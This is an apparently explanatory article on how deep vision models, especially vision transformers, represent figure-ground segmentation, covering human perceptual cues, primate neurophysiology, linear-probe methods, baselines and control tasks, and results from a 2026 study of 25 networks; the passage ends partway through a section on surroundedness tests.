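# Figure-ground segmentation in deep vision models: how it is represented and where it appears across layers

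## What is figure-ground segmentation, and what would count as a network representing it?

Figure-ground segmentation is the division of an image into an object in front, which psychologists call the figure, and whatever lies behind it, the ground. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the dog is the figure and the lawn is the ground. People make this division so quickly that they rarely notice it, even though the photograph's pixels record only colour. Researchers have recently found signs of the same division inside deep neural networks that learned to label photographs, match them with captions or fill in missing pieces. These networks were trained without mask labels, which are human annotations of which pixels belong to an object.

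The Danish psychologist Edgar Rubin devised the best-known demonstration of figure-ground segmentation around 1915. People can see his drawing as a white vase on a black background or as two black profiles facing each other across a white background, but not as both at once. The drawing stays the same when their perception switches, but the contour changes from the edge of the white vase to the edge of the black faces. Assigning a contour to the region on one side of it is called border ownership. Ghose and Peterson (2021), in *Task set and instructions influence the weight of figural priors*, define the figure as the side of a border that looks both shaped and nearer, while the other side has no shape of its own there and seems to continue behind. When a dog stands on grass, for example, people see the line between fur and grass as the edge of the dog, and the grass seems to continue behind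 it.

The definition can be ambiguous even for people looking at a picture with only two regions, because the region that looks shaped is usually, but not always, the one that looks nearer. For example, someone can see the shape of a hole. Ghose and Peterson describe an earlier experiment in which shading on one side of a border suggested a rounded surface curving away, while the other side had the outline of a familiar object. When asked which side was nearer, people chose the shaded side on 92% of trials. Ghose and Peterson instead asked which side was shaped and told participants that familiar objects might appear. Their participants chose the familiar side more often than people had in the earlier experiment, but still chose the shaded side on most trials.

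In a real scene, the same object can be both figure and ground. If a dog stands in front of a chair and the chair stands in front of a wall, the chair is ground at its border with the dog and figure at its border with the wall. A mask with one value per pixel cannot record both roles. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing simple photographs. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of 25 networks, uses photographs that each have a single dominant object.

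### Four neighbouring ideas

Semantic segmentation labels every pixel with a category, such as dog, grass or sky, whether the pixel belongs to the figure or the ground. Figure-ground assignment does not require categories. A driver has to separate an unknown obstacle from its surroundings to steer around it but, as *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* points out, does not have to recognise it.

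Saliency, which is how strongly a part of an image draws attention, is different from being a figure. A patch of glare on a wall can be the most salient thing in a picture and still be part of the wall, and a grey stone on grey gravel is a figure whether or not anyone looks at it. Recordings from monkeys support this distinction. *Figure–ground organization and the emergence of proto-objects in the visual cortex* (von der Heydt, 2015) reviews an experiment in which a monkey saw three objects and had to attend to one. Neurons signalled border ownership at all three, only slightly more strongly at the attended one.

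Figure-ground segmentation is much harder to distinguish from saliency in ordinary photographs. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical regularities in natural scenes that support figure-ground segregation by neural populations*, asked professional annotators to mark one to three figures per scene by picking the main objects they were looking at. This instruction is close to a definition of saliency, so a network that matches such annotations may be tracking what stands out. Artificial images are needed to tell the difference.

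Brooks's *Traditional and new principles of perceptual grouping* defines perceptual grouping as the process of determining which regions and parts of a scene belong together. Grouping doesn't determine what is in front. Someone looking at striped wallpaper can group the dark stripes with each other and the light ones with each other without deciding whether the paper is dark on light or light on dark. *Gestalt laws enhance the representation of figures over backgrounds* (van Ham, Jeurissen and colleagues, 2026) lists similarity, nearness and smooth continuation as cues for grouping, but small size, symmetry, enclosure and convexity as cues that make a region look like a figure.

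Object binding means representing which parts of an image belong to the same individual object. If two dogs overlap on a lawn, a perfect figure-ground map shows them as one region because both are figure, whereas binding must distinguish the parts of one dog from the parts of the other. Figure-ground assignment in this simple form requires a yes-or-no label for each position, while binding requires one for every pair of positions. Friedman and colleagues' annotators could mark a crowd of people or a cluster of leaves as one figure, which is reasonable for figure-ground segmentation but wrong for binding.

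### The cues people use

Five cues matter most for the comparison with networks. Surroundedness means that another region encloses the region on all sides. Convexity means that the region's border bulges outward. Symmetry means that the region's two sides mirror each other, and parallelism means that they stay a constant distance apart, like the edges of a road. Familiarity means that the region's outline matches an object the viewer knows. Any of these cues can mislead. For example, a wall surrounds a window on all sides, but what shows through the window is farther away than the wall.

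van Ham and colleagues measured three of these cues with regions of equal width, so that small size could not give the answer away. Ten people looked at a strip of textured regions and reported whether the region just below the point they were fixating was figure or background. They saw 92% of enclosed regions and 87% of convex regions as figure, and 97% when a region was enclosed, convex and symmetric together. For symmetry alone the number was 66.5%, which with ten people did not differ reliably from the 50% of pure guessing. The strips lay away from the centre of gaze, where symmetry works less well, and other researchers have found it to be an important cue. So a network that ignored symmetry would not be obviously unlike a person.

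Familiarity also seems to affect which region people see as the figure. Gestalt psychologists, who first catalogued these cues in the early twentieth century, held that the visual system finds the figure before matching it against memory. Ghose and Peterson summarise experiments that contradict this, using pictures with two regions of equal area and a border that sketched part of a known object on one side. Viewers saw that side as the figure 76% of the time when the object was upright and 60% when it was upside down. Turning the picture over doesn't change convexity, symmetry or area, so recognition seems to account for the difference. A network that has learned what dogs look like could likewise find a dog from that knowledge alone, without any general information about which shapes tend to be objects, so testing for that general information requires shapes that nobody recognises.

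The usual explanation for why a network would acquire any of these cues is that they reflect regularities in the world. Friedman and colleagues measured filmed and laser-scanned outdoor scenes and found that figures tended to move faster and be nearer than their surroundings. A network that receives only still images cannot use motion, but *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* argues that several shape cues are also rooted in the statistics of natural scenes, and that training on enough photographs could therefore plausibly teach a network to use them.

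### Figure and border signals in the primate brain

Neuroscientists have found neurons that respond more to figure than to ground in monkey visual areas V1, where visual input first reaches the cortex, and V2 and V4, which lie further along. Each neuron has a receptive field, the small part of the visual field in which a stimulus can make it fire. van Ham and colleagues kept the texture inside the receptive fields of V1 neurons identical and changed only whether it lay on a figure or on the background. With all the figure-ground cues combined, 26% of V1 recording sites showed a significant difference. The effect was stronger in V4, where 49 of 75 sites responded more to figures and four responded more to background. However, the V4 receptive fields often included the borders of the regions, so some of this may be a response to shape. The monkeys were judging the contrast of a small striped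 patch at the time, a task for which figure and ground were irrelevant. Papale, Leo and colleagues (2018) found a similar effect in people who had no task. In *Foreground-Background Segmentation Revealed during Natural Image Viewing*, they analysed brain scans of two people looking at 334 photographs and found enhanced foreground signals in every visual area they tested.

Other neurons respond to edges and signal which side owns them. von der Heydt describes a V2 neuron that fired strongly at the right-hand edge of a bright square and hardly at all at the left-hand edge of a dark square, although the two edges were identical within its receptive field. It preferred the same side when the experimenters reversed the contrast. Franken and Reynolds (2021), in *Columnar processing of border ownership in primate visual cortex*, found this selectivity in 350 of 685 single units in V4, or 51%. Williford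 and von der Heydt (2016), in *Figure-Ground Organization in Visual Cortex for Natural Scenes*, also found it in about half of V2 neurons with photographs of complex scenes, within 70 milliseconds of the picture's appearance.

These neurons depend on information from far outside their receptive fields. von der Heydt reports a test with the outline of a square cut into eight fragments, one of which lay in the receptive field. Fragments on the preferred side mostly raised the response and fragments on the other side lowered it, but they had no effect without an edge in the receptive field. He argues that the context must arrive by feedback from higher areas, since signals travelling sideways through V1 or V2 would take about 100 milliseconds, but border ownership appears 10 to 35 milliseconds after a neuron starts to respond. *Figure-Ground Organization in Natural Scenes* (Hu, von der Heydt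 and Niebur, 2019) describes a feedback model built on this principle. The model had fewer than ten free parameters and no training, and its timing agreed closely with that of V2 neurons. Standard image networks only pass results forward from layer to layer, so distant context has to reach a position without feedback.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters, typically 3 by 3 positions, across the image and computes how well each filter matches at every position. The grid of results from one filter is a feature map, and the next layer applies its own filters to the feature maps of the layer before. A unit in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels, a unit in the second on 5 by 5, and a unit in layer n on (2n + 1) by (2n + 1), an area called the unit's receptive field. Most networks also shrink their feature maps at intervals, which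 makes receptive fields grow much faster. An early unit on the border between fur and grass has a receptive field too small to show that the outline closes around a dog. A late unit's receptive field can be large enough, but its feature map may be very coarse, for instance 7 by 7 positions for an image 224 pixels wide.

A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares called patches. If the patches are 16 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and adds a code for the patch's position. It then applies a stack of layers, 12 in the common "base" size and 24 in the "large" size.

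Within each layer, attention heads move information between patches. A head computes three shorter vectors from each patch's vector: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update patch i, it computes (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d for every patch j, where d is the dimension of the key, and applies a softmax over all j to get weights that sum to one. The output for patch i is the weighted average of the values. A patch on the dog's ear can therefore take in information from the tail in the first layer. After attention, a small network processes each patch separately.

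Both steps add their result to the patch's existing vector and do not replace it:

x ← x + attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x)

Here MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the small per-patch network, and the formula omits a rescaling step. Researchers call the vector x the residual stream. What one layer adds to it remains until a later layer cancels it, and anyone can examine the 196 vectors after any given layer. These vectors encode position as well as content, so a readout could do fairly well just by predicting that objects are near the middle of photographs.

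The same architecture can be trained on quite different tasks, including four that require no mask labels. With image labels, the network predicts the category that a person assigned to the whole picture. With image-text matching, used by CLIP, it learns to give a picture and its caption similar vectors and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. With masked-patch prediction, it reconstructs patches of the picture that were hidden from it. With self-distillation, used by the DINO models, a "student" network learns to reproduce the output that a "teacher" network gives for a different crop of the same picture. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's past weights. The last two tasks, in their basic forms, are self-supervised because they come from the images and need no human labels.

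### Present, readable, used

"The network represents figure and ground" can mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence. The weakest claim is that the information is present in a layer, so that some procedure, however elaborate, could recover it from the layer's activity. This claim is nearly trivial because the pixels already contain the information, as a person can tell figure from ground by looking at the image. No layer can add to that information. If S is the figure-or-ground status of each position, X is the image and F is the activity of a layer computed from X, then I(S; F) ≤ I(S; X), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can lose or rearrange information about S, and the rearrangement is more interesting than the loss.

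A stronger claim is that a simple readout can extract the division. The standard readout is a linear probe, a classifier that compares a weighted sum of a patch's numbers with a threshold. The next layer's queries, keys and values are also weighted sums of those numbers (after the rescaling), so the network could also use whatever a linear probe can find. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* makes this argument and reports that probes did much worse on copies of the same networks with random weights, so training makes the division easier to read out. A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because a more powerful probe might have found the division.

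A probe can also read out information that has little to do with figure and ground. In the same study, probes trained on photographs showed no clear tendency to classify symmetric regions as figure, but probes trained on the symmetry images picked out those regions much better. The networks evidently carried readable information about symmetry, but it was only weakly related to whatever the photograph-trained probes had found.

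The strongest claim is that the network uses the figure-ground division to compute its output. Decoding cannot establish this, however accurate it is, and *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* lists this among its limitations. The direct test is to intervene on the internal signal so that the dog's patches carry the value for ground, then see whether the output changes accordingly.

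A network that only has to classify photographs may make no use of the distinction between figure and ground. Fur is good evidence for "dog" wherever it appears, and grass is mild evidence for "cow", so a classifier that separated figure from ground might lose useful evidence. Early convolutional classifiers seem to have worked somewhat like this, since networks that consider only local texture could approximate them quite well.

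Luongo, Liu and colleagues found in *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* that animals can get by in the same way. They rewarded mice for touching the side of a screen that contained a square. The square and its background had similar natural-looking textures, and only their opposite motion distinguished them. After 26 sessions of gradual training, three of four mice had learned the task. But they scored 60%, near chance, on new textures, and they still scored 87% when the experimenters froze the familiar images, which removed the motion cue. The mice had memorised which pattern went with which side. Macaques scored above 90% in their first session, and their performance fell sharply without the motion. A simple feedforward network with no explicit means of segmentation reproduced the mice's dependence on texture.

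## How is figure-ground information decoded and mapped layer by layer?

Researchers usually look for figure and ground inside a network by training a linear probe on each layer while keeping the encoder's weights frozen. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, the July 2026 study of 25 networks, uses this method. It has also appeared under the title *Vision Transformers Learn Gestalt-Like Figure-Ground Cues from Natural Images* (2026). Several small choices in its procedure affect what the scores mean.

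### Fitting a probe to each layer

The study takes its photographs from MSRA-10K, a set of 10,000 pictures that each show one main object, with a mask label separating the object from the scenery. Cheng and colleagues compiled the set for research on detecting salient regions, so its masks mark objects that stand out as well as objects that stand in front. The study resizes each picture to fit the network's input, crops it to a central square, and uses 80% of the pictures for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The procedure then has six steps:

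1. Run each photograph through the frozen encoder and record the vector f of every patch after every layer.
2. Shrink the mask to the patch grid, so that each patch has the label 1 (figure) or 0 (ground).
3. Drop the patches that contain both figure and ground.
4. Fit a separate probe for each layer on the training photographs.
5. Choose the layer whose probe does best on the validation photographs.
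6. Score that layer's probe on the test photographs.

The probe is a logistic regression. It gives the probability p that a patch belongs to the figure:

p = σ(w · f + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight for each number in the patch's vector, which makes 768 weights for a base-size transformer and 1,024 for a large one. The same w applies to every patch in the picture. The bias b, however, has a different value at each position of the grid. It starts at the log-odds of the spatial prior, which is the fraction of training photographs in which that position is figure:

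prior(i, j) = (1/N) Σₙ sₙ(i, j), and b(i, j) starts at log[prior / (1 − prior)]

Here sₙ(i, j) is the label of the patch at row i and column j in photograph n. Suppose a position near the corner is figure in 20% of the training photographs. Its bias starts at log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. If a patch of fur there gives w · f = 3, the probe's output is σ(1.61), or 83%. At a position near the centre that is figure in 80% of the photographs, the same patch gives σ(4.39), or 99%.

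If w were zero, the probe would reproduce the spatial prior, because the separate biases already capture the typical layout of photographs. With a single b for the whole picture, w would have to extract that layout from the patch vectors, and a poor score could mean that the vectors had little information about position. In photographs, colour, texture and the kind of object can all improve on the prior, so the study overstates its result when it concludes that any improvement comes from shape information in the features.

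The fifth step chooses each network's best layer on the validation photographs to avoid inflating its test score. A large transformer has 24 layers, each with its own probe, and the best of 24 scores on the test photographs would be slightly too high by chance. Each network's headline score describes its best layer, which may differ from network to network.

### From the probe's outputs to a map

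A figure-ground map shows the probe's outputs as an image, with one cell per patch. A picture 224 pixels wide gives 14 × 14 cells when the patches are 16 pixels wide, and 16 × 16 cells when they are 14 pixels wide. A few of the 25 networks take larger pictures. The base version of Perception Encoder, which was trained on images and text, takes pictures 512 pixels wide and uses patches 16 pixels wide, so its map has 32 × 32 cells.

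The probe computes each cell's value from that patch's vector alone, so information from the rest of the picture can affect the value only if the network has already moved it into the patch. A coherent dog-shaped region in the map is therefore mildly interesting, because nothing in the probe makes neighbouring cells agree except biases that are the same for every picture. The map can't show whether two neighbouring figure cells belong to the same dog, which is why *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) tests pairs of patches.

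### How researchers score the map

Accuracy is the percentage of patches for which the probe's output falls on the correct side of 50%. It treats an output of 51% and an output of 99% as equally good. Cross-entropy also takes account of confidence. For a patch with label s and output p it is

−[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

averaged over all the test patches. A figure patch adds 0.01 if the output is 99%, 0.69 if it is 50% and 4.6 if it is 1%, so lower is better and confident mistakes cost a lot.

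*Vision Transformers Learn Gestalt-Like Figure-Ground Cues from Natural Images* compares the probe's cross-entropy with that of the spatial prior. The difference is the information gain, and dividing it by the prior's cross-entropy gives the fraction explained:

gain = CE(prior) − CE(probe)

fraction explained = gain / CE(prior) = 1 − CE(probe) / CE(prior)

A fraction of 0 means the probe does no better than the prior, and 1 means it predicts every label correctly with full confidence. For DeiT-3-L, a large transformer trained on image labels, the probe's cross-entropy on photographs is 0.051 and the gain is 0.360. The prior's cross-entropy is therefore 0.051 + 0.360 = 0.411, and the fraction explained is 0.360/0.411 = 0.876. Raising e to the power of minus the cross-entropy gives the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct labels, which is about 66% for the prior and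 about 95% for the probe.

The gain has a useful connection to mutual information. If the prior is accurate, its cross-entropy equals H(S | position), the uncertainty about a patch's label S for someone who knows only where the patch is. No probe can on average get below H(S | f, position), the uncertainty left after someone also knows the patch's vector. So

gain ≤ I(S; f | position)

The gain is a lower limit on what the vector contains about figure and ground beyond position.

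Intersection-over-union is the number of patches that lie in both the predicted figure and the true figure, divided by the number that lie in at least one of them. If a picture has 170 unmixed patches, of which 40 are figure, and the probe marks 42 patches as figure, 38 of them correctly, then the intersection is 38, the union is 44, and the score is 0.86. Accuracy for the same map is higher, at 164/170 or 96%, because it also counts the many easy ground patches. Researchers often average the figure score with the ground score, which here is 126/132 = 0.95, and call the result mean intersection-over-union.

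The fraction explained can be misleading when a probe trained on photographs is tested on artificial images, because the baseline is the prior from the photographs, which can be badly wrong for the new images. For example, a photograph-trained probe on BEiT-3-L, a large transformer trained on masked images and text, labels 73% of patches correctly in images where convexity is the only cue. Its cross-entropy is 0.683, a gain of 0.359 over the baseline, so the fraction explained is 0.344. Assigning every patch a probability of 50% would score almost as well against the same baseline, with a cross-entropy of 0.693 and a fraction explained of 0.335. The probe often picks the correct side but is too confident when it's wrong, and you can't see this from the fraction explained alone. In transfer tests it makes sense to read it together with accuracy.

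### What the baselines rule out

Comparing a result with the spatial prior shows whether position alone could explain it. The prior labels 79.8% of patches correctly on the MSRA-10K photographs, with a mean intersection-over-union of 0.571, without using the content of the picture. An accuracy of 80% therefore doesn't show that a network has found the objects. No method that uses position alone can do better than the prior on similar photographs, except by luck, because the prior is already based on the correct frequency for each position.

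Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, clustered patch vectors from ten kinds of vision transformer and coloured each patch by its cluster. In several networks trained with masked-patch prediction, the key vectors clustered largely by location. In the masked autoencoder, for example, patches in the bottom-left corner fell into the same cluster across images, whatever they contained. Yu and colleagues measure this dependence as I(P; C)/H(C), the mutual information between a patch's position P and its cluster's category C, divided by the entropy of C. They compute the same ratio for the true labels because real scenes also have a layout, with sky at the top and people near the middle. The clusters of the masked networks' keys depended on position more than the true labels did.

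Training a probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network tests whether the probe's score depends on what the network learned. Random weights still mix together the colours of a patch, its neighbours and its position, and a probe can read some of these from the result. If the probe did equally well on random and trained copies, the architecture, the pixels and the probe's own training would explain its score. In the July 2026 study, probes scored much lower with random weights, so these factors alone don't explain the trained network's scores. The gap doesn't show what training added, though, because vectors that distinguish fur from grass, rather than figure from ground, would also beat random ones.

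The last baselines are given the two regions and only choose which is the figure. On the photographs, choosing by area gets 92.4% of patches right, choosing by the region's offset from the centre gets 92.2%, and choosing by overlap with the centre gets 74.6%. These rules have a large advantage over a probe because they are given the outline. But the photographs are also easy, since area alone is nearly enough to identify the figure once the outline is known. The object is usually smaller than the background. A probe with 98% accuracy on MSRA-10K has located the regions well, but it could have done so without any of the finer cues that people use when area doesn't help. In the images that isolate convexity, both regions cover half the picture and the area rule falls to 54.8%.

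Photographs with one central object also contain few of the overlapping objects that make ordinary scenes difficult. Yu and colleagues chose COCO-Stuff because its categories depend less on position than those of other common test sets. Its scenes are more varied, and its labels include backgrounds such as grass and ceiling. But researchers would have to decide which of its many regions count as figure before using it for a figure-ground probe.

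### What to do with patches on the border

Dropping mixed patches gives every remaining patch an unambiguous label, but it can remove much of the object. For example, a square object 100 pixels wide might sit in a 224-pixel picture with its left and top edges 54 pixels from the picture's edges. On a grid of 16-pixel patches, the object touches 49 patches but completely fills only 25. The other 24 contain some ground, so the procedure drops them. A dog's tail 10 pixels wide never fills a patch, so neither the training nor the score includes it.

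The probe is scored only on patches without a border, so its score is weaker evidence about border ownership. A good score shows that the probe can distinguish the interiors of the two regions, but not how accurately the network locates the contour or whether a patch on the contour encodes which side owns it.

Patch size also changes the difficulty of the test. If the same picture is 512 pixels wide, the square touches 225 patches of 16 pixels and the procedure drops 29 of them, or 13% instead of 49%, partly because two of the square's edges line up with the grid. More of the remaining patches then lie close to the outline, where position is a poor guide. This probably explains why the sum of cross-entropy and gain, which should equal the same prior for every network, is 0.411 for DeiT-3-L, 0.421 for the large CLIP network with its 16 × 16 grid and 0.454 for the base Perception Encoder with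 its 32 × 32 grid. The study's table lists a single prior of 0.433, which may be an average over input formats. Small differences between networks with different grids are therefore hard to interpret.

Occupancy thresholds keep more of the patches along the border. The occupancy of a patch is the fraction of its area that a region covers. In *What You Show Is Not What You Get*, Hu and Sucholutsky (2026) use these thresholds to probe SegGPT. SegGPT was trained on segmentation masks, so their results are limited evidence about learning without masks, but their method would work on any encoder. To distinguish a dog from the rest of a scene, they count a patch as dog if the dog covers at least 25% of it and as scene if the scene covers at least 80%, so they exclude only patches with between 20% and 25% dog. To distinguish a body part from the rest of the body, they require at least 25% for the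 part and 50% for the rest. A patch can meet both thresholds, for example with 30% face and 60% body, and they exclude these patches too.

This labeling rule biases the labels toward the object. A patch that is 30% dog and 70% grass counts as dog, so a probe can succeed by detecting that some fur is present, and its map will tend to make objects too large. Hu and Sucholutsky score their probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patch of the first kind gets a higher output than a randomly chosen patch of the second kind, where chance is 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the outputs, so a probe that enlarges every object can still score well.

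*From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026), a study of segmentation in language models that accept images, arranges the probe's outputs in their grid (24 × 24 for an image of 576 patches), interpolates the grid to the full size of the image, and compares every pixel with the original mask. This removes the need to label patches. If a border patch's output is slightly above zero before conversion to a probability, and its neighbour's is far below zero, the interpolated contour lies close to the border patch's centre. The probe can therefore learn to place a contour at a finer scale than the grid. Yu and colleagues instead interpolate the patch vectors and then assign each pixel to a cluster. For a linear probe with a single bias, interpolating the vectors or the outputs gives the same result, because the probe's output for a weighted average of vectors equals the same weighted average of its outputs.

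Pixel-by-pixel scoring can give a low score even when every patch clearly carries the figure-ground division, because the grid is too coarse to capture thin legs and curved outlines. Dropping border patches is better for testing whether the interiors differ, while interpolation is better for measuring how good a mask the layer could provide, so a study interested in both questions would need to report both results.

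### Is the division in the network or in the probe?

In the July 2026 study, the networks were trained without mask labels, but the probe used 8,000 masks to determine the direction w along which figure and ground differ. The probe may therefore have learned the division from the masks, using features from a layer that did not already represent it.

The probe is unlikely to succeed by memorising the training answers, because it is too small to store them. For a base-size network with a 14 × 14 grid, it has 768 weights and 196 biases, or 964 adjustable numbers in total. The training set has 8,000 × 196 patches, about 1.6 million before excluding the mixed ones. The test photographs are also new to the probe.

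A linear probe could still memorize which surfaces are usually figure and which are usually ground. A linear classifier with a bias can assign any combination of two labels to d + 1 points in d dimensions, as long as the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). So if a layer represents fur, feathers, metal, grass and sky with their own typical vectors, a probe with 768 weights can easily learn that the first three are usually figure and the other two usually ground. Its output would look like a figure-ground map, even though the layer encoded only kinds of surface and the probe had learned how to divide them into figure and ground.

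Researchers who study language models have dealt with a similar problem for years. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on a control task, in which each word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Only the probe itself can learn such labels, they argue, since the network had no reason to represent them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure as

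selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

High selectivity suggests that the layer encodes the property, whereas a probe with low selectivity might have done just as well with any other labels. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes labelled parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks but were more selective. This is one reason to prefer a linear probe even when a stronger one would score higher.

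A visual control task could randomly label each kind of surface "figure" or "ground", so that grass might always be figure and fur always ground. If a probe learned these random labels as easily as the real ones, its success on photographs would be poor evidence that the network represents figure and ground as such.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to control tasks that applies here too. Accuracy on its control task dropped substantially when it replaced the trained language model with a random one, so control accuracy depends on the layer as well as the probe. A good layer can lower selectivity by making everything easier to read, including arbitrary labels. In the example with surfaces, high control accuracy would partly reflect the quality of the network's representations. Selectivity is therefore more informative for comparing probes on the same layer than for comparing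 different networks.

Other controls separate content from position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to try to predict success from a language model's internal states. A probe could do this by recognising a state's position and predicting the usual success rate there. The control therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. The equivalent for images would be to swap whole masks between photographs. This would preserve each cell's spatial prior and the object-like shape of each mask, and remove only the connection between mask and picture.

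*Refit the Probe* (2026) does something very similar to this with sequences. It moves whole series of labels from one sequence to another and trains control probes at every layer. On one task, where position alone gives an accuracy of 0.500, the controls stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes reached at least 0.9997. The controls also showed no pattern across layers, which matters when interpreting such a pattern in the real probes. When one analysis was repeated with a small nonlinear network as the probe, accuracy rose from 0.804 to 0.852 in one case and fell from 0.560 to 0.525 in another, but the overall result stayed the same.

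If a nonlinear probe succeeds on a layer where a linear probe fails, the layer contains the information, but the probe may be doing computation that the network never does. With enough capacity and access to all 196 vectors at once, a probe could act as a segmentation network and succeed even on raw pixels. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) points to later work that addresses this problem through probe capacity and description length. Description length is roughly the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the help of the vectors, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A more complex probe therefore reduces description length only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds.

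A simpler probe uses the difference between two averages as its direction, which *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* computes on one set of examples and applies unchanged to another. For figure and ground, this would be the average figure vector minus the average ground vector, which leaves the probe almost no room to learn anything complicated. This method still needs masks to identify which vectors to average.

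Clustering does not use masks for fitting. Yu and colleagues run k-means, an algorithm that groups similar vectors around a chosen number of centres, on the patch vectors of each layer across many pictures. They use labels only afterwards, to match clusters to categories for scoring. If two of these clusters turned out to be figure and ground, the result could not be attributed to a probe trained on masks. Failure to find such clusters would be weak evidence that a layer lacks a figure-ground signal, because k-means follows the largest differences between vectors. Those might be between indoor and outdoor scenes, and a layer can carry a readable figure-ground signal that is smaller.

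The controls in the July 2026 study mostly change the images. The study applies the probe trained on photographs to artificial images whose shapes and textures give no clue about the kind of object, so a stored list of surfaces would not help. These controls don't show that the network uses the direction w. Showing that requires interventions such as those in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (Arnold and Gröbner, 2026).

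### Comparing one layer with another

Decoding results are easiest to compare across layers in a standard vision transformer, where every layer has the same grid and vector length. Each probe therefore has the same number of weights and sees the same labelled patches. The typical size of the vectors' values can still change with depth, which affects how quickly a probe learns. The July 2026 study trained every probe for 2,000 steps and checked the validation curves to confirm that they had all levelled off before the end.

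In a convolutional network, the grid usually shrinks with depth. The table below applies the mixed-patch rule to the same 100-pixel square at four typical grid resolutions for a 224-pixel picture.

| Width of a cell | Grid | Cells filled by the square | Mixed cells | Share of the square's cells dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 56 × 56 | 576 | 100 | 15% |
| 8 pixels | 28 × 28 | 144 | 52 | 27% |
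| 16 pixels | 14 × 14 | 25 | 24 | 49% |
| 32 pixels | 7 × 7 | 4 | 12 | 75% |

At the last resolution, the score for the figure depends on four cells in the middle of the object, and a smaller object might have none. These central cells are the easiest to classify, so accuracy could rise from layer to layer even if the network's ability to separate figure from ground stayed the same. Pixel-by-pixel scoring instead makes late layers look worse than they are, because a 7 × 7 map can't follow a detailed outline.

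Receptive fields grow at the same time, so a rise in the score with depth is partly due to each unit receiving input from more of the picture. Some of that rise would occur in any network of that design. The vectors often get longer too. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, they grow from 256 numbers at the 56 × 56 stage to 2,048 at the 7 × 7 stage, so the last probe has eight times as many weights as the first.

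Researchers can reduce these problems by scoring every layer at the same locations, such as points whose cell contains only figure or only ground even on the coarsest grid. They can also probe each layer of an untrained copy of the network. Because the copy has the same grids, receptive fields and vector lengths, a rise in score across layers that appears only in the trained network must come from what it learned. Occlusion mapping, which covers parts of the image and records how the network's output changes, avoids the coarse grid, but it measures which regions affect the output rather than what a layer contains.

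## Do vision transformers separate figure from ground, and by which cues?

In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (July 2026), a linear probe can separate figure from ground in all 25 vision transformers studied. On each network's best layer, the probe correctly labels between 95.8% and 98.2% of the patches in photographs, compared with 79.8% for the spatial prior and 92.4% for the area rule. Randomly initialised copies of the networks score much lower, but the study reports their scores only in a graph.

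The trained networks' scores on photographs are too close to rank them. The test set has only 1,000 photographs, and the top three networks, the large versions of DeiT-3, BEiT-3 and MAE (a masked autoencoder), score within about a tenth of a percentage point of each other. A high score on photographs also doesn't rule out that the probe has simply memorised which surfaces are usually figure.

### Replacing the textures

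To remove this shortcut, the July 2026 study keeps the outline of the object in each test photograph and fills the regions with random textures or flat random colours. A dog on a lawn might become a dog-shaped patch of gravel on knitted wool. Each photograph yields six versions: one textured and one coloured, the same two with the fillings swapped between figure and ground, and two in which a straight line cuts the figure into parts with different fillings. The study tests the probes trained on photographs on these images without retraining them.

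Most of the probes do well on the retextured images. BEiT-3-L's accuracy rises from 98.1% on photographs to 98.6% on retextured images, while CLIP-B's falls from 96.6% to 96.0%. The largest drop is in FlexiViT-B, which was trained on image labels and goes from 95.8% to 85.8%. DeiT-3-L has the highest score on photographs but ranks 16th on the retextured images, with 94.6%.

These results rule out a stored list of surfaces as the main explanation for most networks, but they are weaker evidence that the networks use shape. The area rule scores 94.4% on the retextured images, better than nine of the 25 networks. It scores higher here than on the photographs, even though the outlines are the same, probably because cutting the figure in two makes the ground more likely to be the largest single region. So a network could do very well by telling the two textures apart and treating the smaller region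 as figure, without any sensitivity to convexity or symmetry. The outlines are also still recognisable, so a network that has learned what dogs look like could use them.

A drop in accuracy is ambiguous too. The networks with the largest drops do much worse with flat colours than with random textures. Both kinds of filling remove the original surfaces, so reliance on those surfaces can't explain the difference. A picture made of two or three flat colours is very unlike a photograph, and some networks may process it poorly for that reason.

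BEiT-3-L's score also doesn't rule out that the model uses texture in photographs. Retextured images have no markings inside the object and no clutter behind it, so the regions are easier to find. Probes trained directly on these images reach 96.4% to 99.7%. The easier regions could compensate for the loss of useful textures.

### Testing one cue at a time

The surroundedness images are better evidence for shape. Each shows a random, unfamiliar shape with background on all sides, again filled with random textures or colours. Half of the shapes cover 8% to 25% of the picture and avoid its centre, and the other half cover 50% to 60%. The area rule, which takes the smaller region as the figure, therefore fails on many of the large shapes and gets only 66.0%. Assuming that the figure is in the middle fails on the small shapes. The spatial prior from photographs gets 72.1%, partly because the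 patches along the picture's edges are always ground.

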